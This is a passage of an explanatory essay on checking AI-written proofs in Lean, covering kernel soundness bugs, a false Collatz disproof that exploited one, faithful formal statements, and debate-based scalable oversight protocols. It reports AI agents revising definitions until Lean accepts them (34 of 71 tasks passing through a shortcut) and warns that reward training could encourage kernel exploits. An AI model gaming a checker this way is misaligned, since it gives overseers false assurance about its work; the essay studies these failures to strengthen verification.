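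The translation exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were trivial, such as misprints or missing assumptions, but 34 were more serious departures from the published record, about one for every 440 pages of literature that specialists had used for decades. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the formalization had to take another route because of a problem in one published argument. The classification itself was still right, although under the basic law of compounding error it would have had almost no chance of being so. Mathematicians tend to notice when a false result contradicts something else they know, and the main ideas of a proof often survive mistakes in the details.

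### What translation still costs

The classification took about 2,900 lines of Lean for each page of the original. Axiom's formalization of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, took some 16 million lines, or about 2,100 per page. At these rates, OpenAI's 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem would need between 130,000 and 180,000 lines, plus more for any background that nobody has formalized yet.

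That background can be much larger than the paper. The Fermat proof has about 100,000 lines for each of Wiles's 129 pages, partly because Wiles could cite results that were not yet in Lean. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, lacked modular curves, Néron models and other standard tools of modern number theory, so the agents had to build them. Axiom aims to fill part of this gap with *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which provides definitions and theorems that later proofs can import. The tools in the Fermat proof are harder to reuse because many of its famous intermediate theorems, such as Ribet's, cover only the special cases that the proof needed.

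Small formalization projects have become affordable. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that should let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model check their own results. In three days, Anthropic researchers using three personal subscriptions formalized Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

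Formal proofs also need maintenance. Lean and Mathlib change often, and code that worked with one version may fail with the next. When Anthropic's team moved the Fermat proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 5,672 of its 29,511 proof files needed individual repairs. Claude's own assessment also found that about a fifth of the lines in these files were exact copies of declarations elsewhere, and that one basic lemma appeared in over 300 files. These problems make the proof a poor foundation for other work, though they don't make it less correct.

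*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalization but objects to calls to do it as quickly as possible. It argues that a badly organized effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

### How Lean accepted a false disproof

The Collatz conjecture says that repeating a simple procedure, starting from any positive whole number, always leads to 1. Each step halves the number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody had proved or disproved the conjecture.

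On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, made with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), the Lean team had a fix one hour after the report.

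The bug was in how the kernel processed definitions of certain nested data types. The kernel dropped some parts of these definitions without checking them, so an invalid expression there went unnoticed. Lean's normal input system would have caught the expression, but a program can send a definition straight to the kernel. The error was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic. The comparator replays proofs through the same kernel, so it offered no protection, as Lean's release notes (2026) for the repaired version acknowledge.

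Nanoda checked the parts that the official kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it accept a certain kind of invalid expression. The false disproof contained an expression of that kind in a part that the official kernel skipped. Nanoda's developers had fixed the bug about a week before Gopinathan's report, so the current version would have rejected the disproof.

Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because models had recently become good enough to find them.

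### When a second kernel helps

Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the proof assistant Isabelle, concluded from the case that storing proof objects for a second checker is like towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first (*Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson, 2026). He knew of no independent checker that had caught a false proof after a proof assistant's own kernel had passed it.

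The weeks that followed gave nanoda a better record. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI and others used AI models to search for more flaws in Lean, and the team tested the results against nanoda:

| Flaw in Lean | Repair announced | Did nanoda catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a data type (Collatz) | 28 July | The old version did not, because of a separate bug |
| Several programming mistakes | 1 August | Yes, all of them |
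| Comparison results that depended on earlier comparisons | 21 August | Yes |
| Faulty test of whether an expression is a statement | 21 August | No |
| Memory error on large machines | 21 August | Unaffected |

Nanoda would therefore have stopped most of these exploits. This answers only part of Paulson's objection, because people already knew about the flaws when they ran these tests, and most of the exploits were presumably designed to fool only the official kernel. Someone who wants a false proof to pass both programs will look for flaws in both.

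A second kernel greatly reduces the risk of accepting an accidental mistake, which would have to get past a different flaw in each kernel. It helps less against a determined search for flaws, because an attacker can exploit different flaws in different kernels with one proof, as in the Collatz case. Each further kernel makes this harder, but no number of kernels protects against a flaw they all share. The same limit applies to repeated checks by language models.

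Some programs share a flaw because one was copied from another. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its treatment of data types follows the official kernel's code. Nanoda seems to have had the same flaw as the official kernel in the fourth row of the table, even though Bailey wrote nanoda separately. The Lean team believes that lean4lean did not have that flaw.

Quick repair limits the damage once someone reports a flaw, but it doesn't address unreported flaws or recheck proofs that Lean has already accepted. Rechecking those proofs takes only computing time, whereas a gap in human refereeing would require the referees to start again. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. However, training that rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof could make such exploits more common, as similar training did with the flawed checkers in the previous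 section.

### Smaller kernels and verified kernels

Paulson's remedy is to put less in the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for recursive data types, and the Collatz bug was in those rules. Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq, also has a large kernel, and Paulson traces a number of its soundness bugs to rules for recursive functions. Systems such as HOL Light start with a few basic principles and derive the rest as theorems, so a mistake in a derivation makes it fail instead of creating a contradiction. The derivations are laborious, but developers have to do them only once.

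Lean's designers also wanted a simpler kernel than Coq's, and for a long time this seemed to work. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. That may be partly because few people were looking. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) attributes the rise in bug discoveries to AI models, which also found bugs in other proof assistants.

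Another remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction if set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's code, including those that two independently written kernels might share. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in Lean in November 2026, people used con-leche to check it.

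Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so the assurance is partly circular. A flaw in the official kernel would matter only if it hid a mistake in that particular proof, which is much less likely than a flaw somewhere in the kernel. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, so Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The two versions use different compilers, so a compiler bug is unlikely to affect both in the same way.

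Lean now includes both checkers, as well as nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command runs them all. But de Moura warns that the present method of passing proofs to external kernels does not scale to the largest projects. One project already has more than 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of over a billion.

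## Whether the formal statement says what the paper claims

However many kernels accept a proof, they certify only the statement written in Lean. If that statement differs from the theorem in the paper, the theorem in the paper may still be unproved or even false. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem and is equivalent to this definition:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
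  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The second line means that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. Many mathematicians count the natural numbers from 1, but Lean's ℕ starts at 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because this code only defines a statement and doesn't try to prove it. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be nonzero fixes the statement.

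This mistake would probably come to light quickly, because every attempt to prove the statement would fail. A mistake that makes the statement *easier* is more dangerous. Suppose that someone adds the missing conditions but puts *n* in the wrong place:

```
∀ a b c : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → ∃ n ≥ 3, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Now the statement is only that no three positive numbers satisfy the equation for *every* exponent from 3 up. That is true and easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof. If *c* is larger than both *a* and *b*, then *cⁿ* eventually exceeds *aⁿ* + *bⁿ*, and otherwise the sum is always larger.

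An AI system that revises its statements and definitions until Lean accepts the file will tend to make mistakes of this kind. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks from a group of AI agents because of a shortcut in a definition.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

Xena lists four questions that a reader should ask before trusting a Lean proof, especially one written by AI. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the Riemann proof on 20 November 2026, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four for it:

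| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Yes. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Yes. Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Yes. Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

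Programs can answer the last three questions. The first needs somebody who knows what the theorem is supposed to mean.

Xena counts 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. For about 38 of them (13 percent), the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Some of the code covers only intermediate results, and Xena's impression is that OpenAI published before finishing the formalizations.

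One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an inequality in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Xena calls this result impressive, but it is not the conjecture. The comparator would not reveal the difference if its reference file also stated the corollary. As of 12 November, nobody had systematically compared the other papers' statements with their code, though Xena says there was no particular reason to expect failures.

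### Errors in definitions

A short statement can depend on many definitions. Mathlib lacks several definitions needed to state the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, so one Lean version relies on over 10,000 lines of additional code. Axiom's classification theorem imports over 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that determine its meaning. Many of these define the sporadic groups, the 26 finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family.

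The kernel stops errors from accumulating in a proof, but it does not stop them from accumulating in definitions. If each line independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake that changes the meaning, the basic law gives:

| Statement | Lines to read | Lines in the whole proof | Chance that all the lines to read are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | about 20 | 17.4 million | 99.8% |
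| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 | 43.1 million | 57% |
| Hodge conjecture | over 10,000 | statement only | under 37% |

The error rate is invented, and the count for the Riemann hypothesis relies on Mathlib's definitions being correct. Even so, reading the statement is far less work than reading the proof. At one line a minute without a break, reading the 5,600 lines would take 93 hours, and reading the full classification proof would take 82 years.

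Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is evidence because the theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list. If the code for one sporadic group accidentally defined a different group, the real one would be missing, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But a proof would not rule out a definition that is too broad. If one entry on the list accidentally covered every group, the theorem would be trivial. The Hodge statement comes without a proof, so it lacks even this evidence.

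Some errors come from conventions that are harmless once a reader knows them. A function in Lean must have a value for every input, so Lean defines 1/0 as 0, and Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes how the matrix convention made an AI agent's translation of a textbook exercise false. The exercise states that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation looked faithful, but in Lean the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions and does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10.

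### How often machine translations are wrong

Zhang and colleagues had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. They accepted a translation if it compiled and if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave it at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample of 59 translations by another system, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 92 percent of the time.

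| Translator | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but found to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 24% | 20% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 agent with search and Lean feedback | 87% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94% | 83% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96% | 83% | 1.3% |

All percentages are shares of the 227 statements. For the two newest models, GPT-5.2 was the only judge. The last column covers only rejected translations. Human reviewers examined the ones from the GPT-5.2 agent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined the others.

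Of the agent's translations that compiled, 27 percent were wrong. Letting the agent test its drafts in Lean raised the share that compiled by 49 percentage points on average, but raised the share that the judges accepted by only 27. Evidently, repairing a statement until it compiles often changes its meaning. In one translation, a condition meant to restrict every loop in a region no longer depended on the loop, so it was always true.

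The newest models did far better, although the table may make them look better than they are. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, the AI reviewers miss about one error in six, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. The reviewers confirmed an error in only 4 of their 54 rejected translations. One would expect this loss of precision when the writer improves and the checker stays the same.

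Harder statements are still difficult to translate, at least for small models. In *MathForm* (2026), two experts assessed translations by an 8-billion-parameter model. On the stricter of two measures, 77 percent of them passed on one benchmark but only 42 percent on a harder one. Statements in research papers may be harder still, because the papers often introduce definitions that no library contains.

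### Testing a statement

The obvious test is for an expert to read the statement, preferably phrase by phrase. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for this comparison, with 4,982 links between phrases in ordinary mathematical language and the matching pieces of Lean. But experts disagree and make mistakes. In the random sample from Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on only 76 to 91 percent of the translations. In another set, the majority accepted a translation that had lost the condition *a* ≤ *b*, without which the statement is false.

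Another test is to translate the Lean statement back into prose and compare the result with the original. This works best if the translator sees the code without the original or a name that identifies the theorem. A model given the name `FermatsLastTheorem` may repeat the well-known statement instead of translating the code. Even a faithful translation of the faulty version could begin "for all natural numbers", which sounds right to a reader who takes the natural numbers to start at 1.

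*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) adds a formal comparison to this round trip. In a small trial on traffic and wildlife rules, one of the researchers judged 25 translations without seeing the program's verdicts and broadly agreed with them. But a round trip cannot detect a misreading if the same one occurs in both directions.

A model may also correct errors in the original as it translates. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests for this by planting errors in mathematical reasoning and checking whether the translation preserves them. If the translation fixes an error, Lean may certify a true statement while the paper's claim is false. Pseudo-Formalization has the same weakness when it rewrites a proof as modules.

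Trying small and extreme cases, such as 0, 1 or the empty set, takes little effort. It would have exposed the faulty Fermat statement at once, and the matrix exercise almost as fast. A related trick is to remove one condition at a time and look for a counterexample. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* does this with Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis:

If *ζ*(*s*) = 0 and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½.

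Without the condition on negative even numbers, *s* = −2 is a counterexample, because *ζ*(−2) = 0. David Loeffler's first version of the statement left out the condition that *s* is not 1, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but in Lean it must have one. If Lean's arbitrary value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value turned out to be about −0.98, so the first version was right by luck.

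One can also derive known consequences from a statement. According to Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland connected the Riemann proof to two facts about whole numbers that are known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. One of them, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, is that every positive whole number *n* satisfies

*σ*(*n*) ≤ *H* + exp(*H*) × ln(*H*), where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*

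and *σ*(*n*) is the sum of the divisors of *n*. For *n* = 12 the divisors add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.3. Someone who doubts Lean's definition of the zeta function can read this inequality instead, which needs only basic arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms. If the zeta function had been defined wrongly, it would be very surprising if the formal hypothesis still implied the inequality.

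Finally, two people or models can formalize a statement separately, and Lean can check a proof that each version implies the other. Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of accepted translations and found such proofs for 113. The other 70 pairs may also be equivalent, since the search for proofs was limited. Even equivalent versions might both misstate the paper's claim, for example if both include 0 in the natural numbers and the paper does not.

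*A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) could provide a good test of the formal statement of the classification theorem. It constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves how many elements each has. A proof that Axiom's definitions give the same 15 groups would rule out most mistakes in that part of the 5,600 lines.

### Does mechanical checking replace understanding?

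In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to OpenAI's October release. They object that a formal proof may rest on a bad definition, that people must trust the software that checks it, and that an unreadable proof is useless even if it is correct.

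Their example of a bad definition is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that

vertices − edges + faces = 2

Euler's formula states that a solid's number of vertices, minus its edges, plus its faces, equals 2. This holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hole inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler had only simpler solids in mind, and mathematicians took about another hundred years to work out which solids the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI-written definitions to contain similar gaps, which people will have to find.

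Formalization can also expose such gaps. Euler would have had to define a solid in Lean before proving anything about it, and a proof would have failed if the definition included picture frames. Fukui, a psychiatrist, had a similar experience with a 60-page attempt to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The manuscript showed that certain polynomials were not perfect squares, and then assumed that their *values* were never perfect squares, which does not follow. For example, *t*² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but it equals 1, a perfect square, when *t* = 0. Fukui noticed the gap only when Lean required the assumption to be stated as a separate claim.

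Filippo Nuccio, a maintainer of Mathlib, argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that people understand mathematics better by formalizing it. This is plausible for someone who does the formalizing, but AI agents wrote nearly all of the largest formal proofs.

DeMillo and Lipton rightly cite the kernel bugs of 2026 in discussing trust. But they overstate their case when they blame shared blind spots for nanoda's acceptance of the false Collatz disproof, since nanoda and the official kernel had different bugs. They also predict that formal checking will never succeed for truly interesting theorems, but Alpöge released the Riemann proof two days after their paper appeared.

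Their objection about usefulness is harder to answer, and the Riemann proof illustrates it. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note instead of a paper, and admitted not having mastered the mathematics around the argument. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go so far as to say that a proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight.

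That seems too strict a condition for knowing that a theorem is *true*. For example, Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers is guaranteed to be fast and correct if a generalized Riemann hypothesis holds. The same Lean code proves that hypothesis, so anyone can now rely on the test. But the certificate hardly helps people who want to use the proof's *ideas* elsewhere.

In April, Miranda (2026) suggested a division of labour in *Asking the Right Question*: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." Fukui proposes something similar for refereeing papers. Experts would agree on the formal statement before anyone tries to prove it, a kernel would check the proof, and people would then work out why the statement is true. Agreeing on the statement first also keeps a writer from drifting towards an easier one. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, a public collection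 of open problems stated in Lean, could be a starting point.

This division works very well when the formal statement is 20 lines long and uses definitions that experts have already checked. It is much less attractive when the statement is 10,000 lines of new code, because checking that code takes a lot of human attention, which DeMillo and Lipton consider scarce. It also leaves understanding the proof to people, and journals and universities give little credit for explaining someone else's theorem.

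As a test, DeMillo and Lipton propose that AI companies choose one theorem, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain the proof and answer the audience's questions. Alpöge could not have done this for the whole Riemann proof when it came out, but within days three mathematicians had proposed an open online collaboration to write a version that people can read.

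## Checking a few places instead of the whole argument

Learned verifiers and proof assistants go through an argument from beginning to end. Someone with less time might check 100 random steps out of 10,000. If exactly one of the 10,000 is invalid, this finds it with a probability of 1 percent, and raising the probability to 99 percent would take 9,900 steps. But if 5 percent of the steps are invalid, 90 are enough:

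P(at least one invalid step in the sample) = 1 − 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 99 percent

The formula does not depend on the argument's length, so checking 90 steps is as informative for an argument of ten million steps as for one of 10,000.

Sampling can therefore show that few steps are invalid, but not that none are. That is enough if the argument is robust, meaning that its conclusion survives when a small fraction of its supporting claims are wrong. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) defines robustness precisely for computations that consult an outside source of answers, such as a human expert. A computation is *ε*-robust if changing up to a share *ε* of those answers never changes the result. For example, if 700 of 1,000 experiments support a hypothesis, a majority still supports it after 199 of them turn out to be mistaken, so the majority verdict is 19.9 percent robust. Only original mistakes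 count towards *ε*, so in the odd-number argument at the beginning, the one bad step would count but the two claims that depend on it would not.

Sampling can still work on an argument that isn't robust, provided the writer first rewrites it so that a single error shows up in many places. Without that rewriting, someone has to know where to look.

### Making one error visible almost everywhere

Suppose a writer treats the numbers 3 and 5 as the first two points on a straight line and also records the points that follow: 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and so on. If someone changes the 5 to a 6, the line becomes 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, and every entry after the first is different. Error-correcting codes do the same for longer messages. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) explains that any two valid encodings differ in many positions.

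A probabilistically checkable proof applies this idea to the steps of an argument. Take a list of 1,000 numbers, each of which should be the square of the one before. (To keep the numbers small, all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime.) The writer finds the polynomial *A* of degree at most 999 that passes through the list, so that *A*(1) is the first number, *A*(2) the second, and so on. All 999 steps are right exactly if *A*(*x* + 1) − *A*(*x*)² is zero at *x* = 1, 2, …, 999. By ordinary algebra, this is the same as saying that there is a polynomial *Q* with

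*A*(*x* + 1) − *A*(*x*)² = (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) … (*x* − 999) × *Q*(*x*)

The writer supplies the values of *A* and *Q* at two million points. If even one square is wrong, no *Q* makes the two sides equal everywhere. Both sides have degree at most 1,998, so they can agree at no more than 1,998 points. A checker that tests the equation at one random point will detect the error with a probability above 99.9 percent, and it has to read only three of the writer's numbers. (The full construction also tests whether those numbers really come from polynomials of low degree, since a writer could otherwise invent values that satisfy the equation.)

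The PCP theorem, proved in the 1990s, shows that any solution a program can check in reasonable time has an encoding of this kind. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) notes that reading three randomly chosen bits of the encoding is enough for a meaningful check. Repeating the check makes it as reliable as needed.

This only works if the argument is fully formal. The rule "each number is the square of the one before" is a formula, so the checker can apply it at *x* = 1,500,000, even though the list has no entry there. One could also translate Lean's rules into formulas, though much longer ones. But if the rule is "an expert finds this step convincing", the checker can't apply it at 1,500,000, because there is no step there for the expert to judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the PCP theorem is false for computations that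 can query a black box, such as the expert's judgment.

The same is true of the main theorem about interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Chen and colleagues explain that if the result depends on all of the expert's answers, a checker has to verify each one. They also prove that one query is enough if the source of answers is itself a low-degree polynomial. One can extend any database to such a polynomial, but nobody knows how to do this for human judgement.

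A kernel can check all of a fully formal argument, so the encoding saves only computing time, not the hard work of formalization. That could still be useful for something as large as the Fermat proof, because a laptop could in principle check an encoded record of the build in much less time than the build takes.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Debate keeps the human judge and adds a second model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One model, the writer, defends a result, and another, the critic, disputes it. They narrow their disagreement until the judge can settle it, even if the judge could not have followed the whole argument.

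In the simplest version, the halving protocol, the two models agree on where a computation of *T* steps starts but disagree on where it ends.

1. The writer states the position halfway through.
2. The critic picks the half that contains the mistake. If the halfway position is wrong, that is the first half, and otherwise it is the second.
3. They repeat this with the chosen half until only one step remains.
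4. The judge checks that step. The writer wins if it is valid, and the critic wins if it is not.

A computation of *T* steps takes log₂ *T* rounds, rounded up. The Towers of Hanoi solution with 1,048,575 moves would take 20 rounds, and a computation of a billion steps would take 30. In the Hanoi example, the judge has to check that about 20 positions are possible, but checks only one move. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that honest debaters need time proportional to *T* log *T*, not much more than the computation itself takes. An honest critic can win even against a writer with unlimited computing power, because it can work out each halfway position for itself.

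In another version of their protocol, which suits written proofs better, the writer submits the whole proof, the critic names one bad step, and the judge reads that step and whatever it relies on. The judge's work then hardly depends on the length of the proof, though the critic, which is a model, still has to read all of it. A mistake by either the critic or the judge can let a flawed proof through. If the critic finds a fatal mistake 90 percent of the time, and the judge then decides correctly 95 percent of the time, the debate catches about 86 percent of fatally flawed proofs.

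People may also disagree about a step, in which case the judge has to poll many of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the size of this poll need not grow with *T*, as long as small changes in people's opinions change the final result only a little. This condition holds for an average over a population, but not for whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, which a single changed answer reverses. With the constants in the published protocol, the poll would still take about 20 million judgements, even if the result changed no more than the opinions did.

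Debate also needs a judge who can benefit from it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) bases the finding in its title on 200 debates in which one model defended a true statement and another defended a false one, with three turns each. These debates did not narrow down to a single step, so the result may not apply to the halving protocol, but it is a reason not to assume that a weaker model can replace the human judge.

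Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally capable models, one of which argues for the truth. If the critic has the same blind spot as the writer, the critic won't challenge the resulting error. The UK AI Security Institute adds that models might not try some winning strategies in training, such as good counterarguments, and that there is no reliable way yet to rule this out.

### Errors that neither side can find

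The halving protocol fails if the critic knows that the result is wrong but cannot tell which half contains the mistake. Suppose *N* is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and the writer claims that *N* is prime. To support this, it divides the whole numbers from 2 to √*N* into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor of *N*. Nine of these ten claims are true, and one is false because its range contains the smaller of the two primes.

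Both models can use a fast primality test to learn that *N* is not prime. But the test does not find a divisor, and no publicly known method can find one in a reasonable time. So the critic can only guess which range to dispute, and it will be right one time in ten. The writer then divides that range into ten smaller ones, and the critic has to guess again. After about 300 rounds, the judge will almost certainly see a true statement, that a particular number does not divide *N*, and the writer will win.

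This is an obfuscated argument, a wrong argument broken into parts so that nobody involved can efficiently find the false part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) takes the example from Beth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020 after such arguments came up in experiments.

The protocols from 2024 avoid the problem by requiring the writer to be able to produce every step in a form the judge could check. In the example, that would mean around 10³⁰⁰ divisions. Writing out the steps is a normal requirement for a mathematical proof, but it removes one of the original attractions of debate, that the models could expand only the small part of an argument they disagreed about.

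### Giving probabilities instead of finding the error

In prover-estimator debate, the second model no longer has to find the false part:

1. The prover divides its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities that they are true, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim.
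4. In the last round, a human judges the remaining subclaim, which counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The prover earns the difference between this number and the estimator's probability if it named the right direction, and loses the same amount if it did not.

Smaller rewards in the earlier rounds penalize an estimator whose probabilities for the parts do not fit its probability for the whole.

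In the factoring example, the estimator knows that *N* is not prime, so it can say that exactly one range contains a divisor and that all ten are equally likely. Each subclaim then has a 90 percent chance of being true, although the chance that all ten are true is zero. Suppose, for simplicity, that a judge could check a range directly. If the prover says that 90 percent is too low for some range, it earns 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is

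0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover cannot profit from an error that it cannot find either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds for a debate with *d* levels. They use a number *ρ* that measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. An honest prover that can answer every subclaim earns at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does. And for every prover, there is an estimator that keeps its average reward to at most

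P(prover's answer is correct) / *ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ + *η*

where *η* can be as small as one likes if the estimator uses enough computing power. The prover therefore does best by giving correct answers. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, an honest prover earns at least 1/256, and one that is right half of the time earns at most 1/512 plus *η*. It takes many debates to detect such a small difference.

The theorem shows that a good estimator exists but leaves training to find it, because the proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting it against the true answers, which nobody has in practice. The limit on the estimator's size also contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, this factor is over a billion. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict on any one of them.

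The number *ρ* comes from the stability condition. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*. If two thirds of a large set of studies support a drug, and the conclusion is that a majority do, *ρ* is 4, because reversing the majority would take errors in a quarter of the supporting studies. In the factoring example, *ρ* is 10, because the estimator can make the conclusion certainly false by lowering each subclaim's probability by only ten percentage points.

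The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, which measure how likely each subclaim is given the others. The correct definition uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. In the factoring example, each range has a 90 percent chance of containing no divisor, but that chance falls to zero if the other nine contain none. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now among the paper's authors, found the error and corrected it in 2026.

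If a prover can find only unstable arguments, its answer may be rejected even though it is correct. The protection against wrong answers does not depend on stability.

### Picking the part at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler successor with stronger guarantees. The writer divides a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, and the writer loses if the objection is correct. Otherwise the critic picks one subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that one.

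The critic gives each subclaim a weight, such that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. It makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible, and this minimum is the same *ρ* as before. Then it picks one subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the writer's conclusion is false, the subclaims the writer got wrong have a total weight of at least 1, so the critic picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

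Suppose an argument counts 66 of 99 papers as supporting a claim, and the claim needs a majority. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be miscounted to reverse the verdict. The critic gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so *ρ* = 66/17 ≈ 3.9, and if 17 are miscounted, it has a 26 percent chance of picking one of them. If the argument counted only 50 papers as supporting the claim, one error would reverse the verdict, and *ρ* would be 50.

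Over *d* levels, one debate catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. If each of the 99 papers depends on 99 others in the same way, for three levels in total, about 270 debates will catch a false conclusion 99 percent of the time. Each debate ends with one human judgement, so this takes about 270 judgements, whereas checking everything at the lowest level would take 99³ = 970,299. The guarantee holds for every question. Each model's best strategy is to follow the protocol honestly, whatever the other does.

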